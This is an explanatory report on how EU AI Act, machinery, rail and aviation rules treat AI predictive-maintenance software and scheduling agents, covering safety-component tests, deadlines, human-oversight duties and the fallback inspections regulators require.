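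Critical infrastructure has a narrower test, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, calls "a narrow gateway". The European Commission's draft doesn't treat an AI tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline as high-risk, because the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. Another example is AI that predicts infrastructure maintenance needs as one of several precautions, which the Commission says "merely helps prevent failures". But the Commission considers an AI pressure sensor in a water-supply system a safety component.

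These examples seem inconsistent with the draft's chapter on products, which treats detecting a worn part as a safety function. In the chapter on infrastructure, a robot that patrols a heating plant and can only detect problems has no safety function. The difference comes partly from the infrastructure test, which requires a direct effect on safety, but a supplier that sells the same monitoring software to a compressor manufacturer and a gas network could reasonably be confused.

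The pipeline reasoning is sound only while every other safeguard stays in place. If the operator starts to inspect the pipeline half as often because the model detects no problems, the model is no longer just an extra precaution, and the supplier may not know this.

Applied to three systems, the rules give roughly these results:

| System | Safety component? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of bearing wear on the ammonia compressor | Probably, if its supplier sells it to prevent releases or if a missed warning would endanger people | High-risk only if the product it belongs to needs third-party assessment, which an ordinary compressor usually doesn't |
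| AI that predicts runaway pressure in a vessel and triggers a shutdown | Yes, by the Commission's own example | High-risk if the vessel needs third-party assessment |
| AI that plans maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No, under the Commission's draft | Not high-risk |

The same software monitoring the same compressor bearing could have a different legal status depending on the product it is sold as part of. The compressor's casing may fall outside the pressure-equipment law, but the ammonia vessels connected to it often fall within it, and an assembled refrigeration unit may need an outside assessment. If the supplier sells the software as a safety component of that whole unit, the software could be high-risk.

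An agent that schedules work for an entire plant is even harder to classify. The draft's test for products is whether the AI is, or is intended to be, part of a regulated product. Add-ons and remote services can qualify, but a scheduler in the plant's business software may not be part of any particular product. It could postpone the proof tests of 50 safety valves and still fall outside the high-risk category, even though one error in it could do more harm than an error in a single valve's software.

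Regardless of this classification, Directive 2009/104/EC also requires EU employers to have competent people inspect work equipment whose deterioration could be dangerous. As in the United States, employers keep that duty when software proposes the inspection date.

### The dates, and the exception for machinery

The original deadline for most high-risk requirements was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready.

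| Type of high-risk system | Date | Where the detailed requirements are |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| AI in products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 | AI Act |
| AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Suppliers may also keep selling new units of an existing type and model if the design is unchanged. Industrial equipment can run for decades, so some maintenance software could stay outside the requirements for a long time. A supplier that replaces the language model inside an agent might lose this exemption, but whether that counts as a "significant change" will probably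 depend on what the new model does.

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organization, concludes that in principle a manufacturer won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

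The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, software can be a safety component, and third-party assessment is required for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A model that keeps learning after installation and shuts down a compressor seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether a model that stopped learning at the factory does. Software that only estimates bearing life and sends the figure to an analyst may not perform a safety function under this regulation, because the regulation defines safety components differently from the AI Act.

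The regulation may also treat a plant as the manufacturer of a machine the plant has modified, with a manufacturer's duties. This can happen when the original manufacturer didn't foresee the physical or digital change and the change creates a new hazard or a higher risk that calls for new protective measures. Giving an agent control over a compressor's load might qualify, while reading data from the compressor is unlikely to.

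### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Omnibus didn't amend it. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
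- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Oversight measures have to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The supplier can build some into the software and leave others for the plant to carry out. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only certain biometric identification systems need confirmation by two people.

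Article 14 would help a supervisor who disagreed with the software's advice to run the compressor until day 45. The supervisor could reject the advice, but would need enough information to know why. The article would help much less if the software failed to escalate a decision, because nobody would know to step in. A system could have a clear screen and a stop button and still postpone the wrong job without alerting anyone.

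The EU AI Act covers missed escalations, where the system fails to hand a decision to a technician, only through its requirements on risk management and accuracy in Articles 9 and 15, if at all. A supplier has to identify foreseeable risks and test the system against measures chosen beforehand. A sensible supplier of maintenance AI would include the rate of missed escalations among those measures, but the Act doesn't mention that rate or set a limit for it.

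If a supervisor uses the stop button to switch off a faulty agent, the compressor keeps running and its bearing keeps wearing, with nobody monitoring the wear. A safe state for monitoring software should therefore include a message telling somebody that monitoring has ended.

For machinery, the Omnibus creates a gap that seems easy to miss. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on human oversight (Article 14), quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting into the Machinery Regulation, but not Article 26. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled machine will therefore have to make oversight possible, but Article 26's duty to assign a competent person with enough authority won't apply directly to the plant. General workplace-safety law still requires competent staff, though in less specific terms.

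### Advice on AI in industrial control systems

Governments have also published advice more direct than the legislation. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published principles for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions there. Their reasons include that these models can give different answers to the same input and state false information fluently.

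The agencies describe predictive maintenance as one use of AI in industry, and they don't oppose it. They want people to remain responsible for safety, operators to be able to check the AI's output against other information, and the plant to be able to continue safely if the AI fails or is switched off. They also warn that staff who rely too much on AI may lose skills.

Under this advice, a language model could read the compressor's maintenance history and draft a message about the seal, but a supervisor would decide whether to keep the machine running. The caution about safety decisions should also apply to postponing the shut-off valve's proof test, even though that may look like scheduling.

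The principles aren't binding, and the cyber-security agencies that published them don't usually inspect a plant's maintenance. They are useful to a plant mainly as a benchmark. After an accident, a company that had let a language model postpone safety tests would have to explain why it had ignored the advice of seven governments.

### Railways: fewer inspections by eye

Rail track shows how a regulator responds when a company asks to replace human inspection with automated measurement. US federal rules require qualified inspectors to look at many busy main lines twice a week. Railroads can also use instruments on ordinary trains to measure the distance between the rails and check whether they are straight and level.

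The Federal Railroad Administration let several railroads test frequent automated track measurement with fewer visual inspections. The railroads reduced the visual inspections in stages and reported the defects they found, so the agency could check whether the track got worse. BNSF, a large freight railroad, then received a waiver for some of its lines. The agency refused to extend the waiver to other lines, but a federal appeals court set the refusal aside in 2023 because the agency hadn't adequately explained it. A regulator that wants to keep human inspections may therefore have to show what they add.

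In 2025 the railroads' trade association asked for an industry-wide waiver to cut visual inspections from two a week to two a month on track with automated measurement. In December, news agencies reported that the regulator had allowed a reduction to one a week but had not accepted the association's proposal to allow up to three days for some repairs.

The difference matters for faults that the instruments can't measure, such as a cracked joint bar or a blocked drain. As with proof tests, such a fault goes undiscovered for half the inspection interval on average, which is about 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and 7.6 days with two a month. Better measurement of the rails' position doesn't shorten these times.

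The union that represents track workers objected on those grounds. The railroads' best reply is that geometry faults are dangerous too, and that a train can measure them far more often than a person can. Both arguments are sound because they concern different faults. A count of all defects could fall while the few that only a person can see become more dangerous, so a trial should report the two groups separately. (The waivers concern track, not the wheel bearings that caused the accident at East Palestine.)

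### Aircraft: evidence for each fault

Aviation regulators tend to examine one monitored fault at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had guidance on health and usage monitoring systems for helicopters, which track vibration and wear in parts such as gearboxes. A company can install such a system for information only. If it wants a "maintenance credit", meaning the monitoring replaces or changes an accepted maintenance task, it needs approval for that particular use.

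The applicant first works out what could happen if the monitoring failed. The more serious the consequence, the stronger the evidence has to be. For serious cases, the FAA looks for direct evidence that the system detects the fault, such as damaged parts found in service or tests with deliberately damaged parts. It also describes a controlled introduction, in which the operator gains experience with the new method before relying on it fully. The approval covers everything from the sensor to the ground software and the instructions for maintenance staff.

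Good results on bearings would therefore earn no credit for gears. This is stricter than an overall accuracy score and better suited to rare, dangerous faults. The drawback is the cost of testing damaged parts. Aircraft manufacturers can spread it over a whole fleet of identical gearboxes, but the ammonia plant has only one compressor of its type.

Since 2019, rules overseen by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have required many helicopters on commercial offshore flights over hostile seas to carry vibration health monitoring. The monitoring is an additional layer of protection, and the requirement to install it didn't by itself abolish other inspections. That is sensible after accidents like the loss of the helicopter G-REDL, where the vibration data were poor at revealing damage to the gear that failed.

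An international board that includes the FAA and EASA agreed in 2018 on a way to add health monitoring to airliner maintenance programmes. The manufacturer first identifies the conventional task, such as an inspection at a fixed interval, and then considers whether monitoring could replace all or part of it. The airline can still use the conventional task, so it has an established inspection to return to if the monitoring stops working. A plant that deletes its old schedule when it installs new software loses that fallback.

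In both the United States and the EU, an authorized person or organization must certify maintenance work before the aircraft flies again. Even if monitoring software reports that a gearbox is healthy, someone with the legal authority to refuse still has to sign the release after maintenance.
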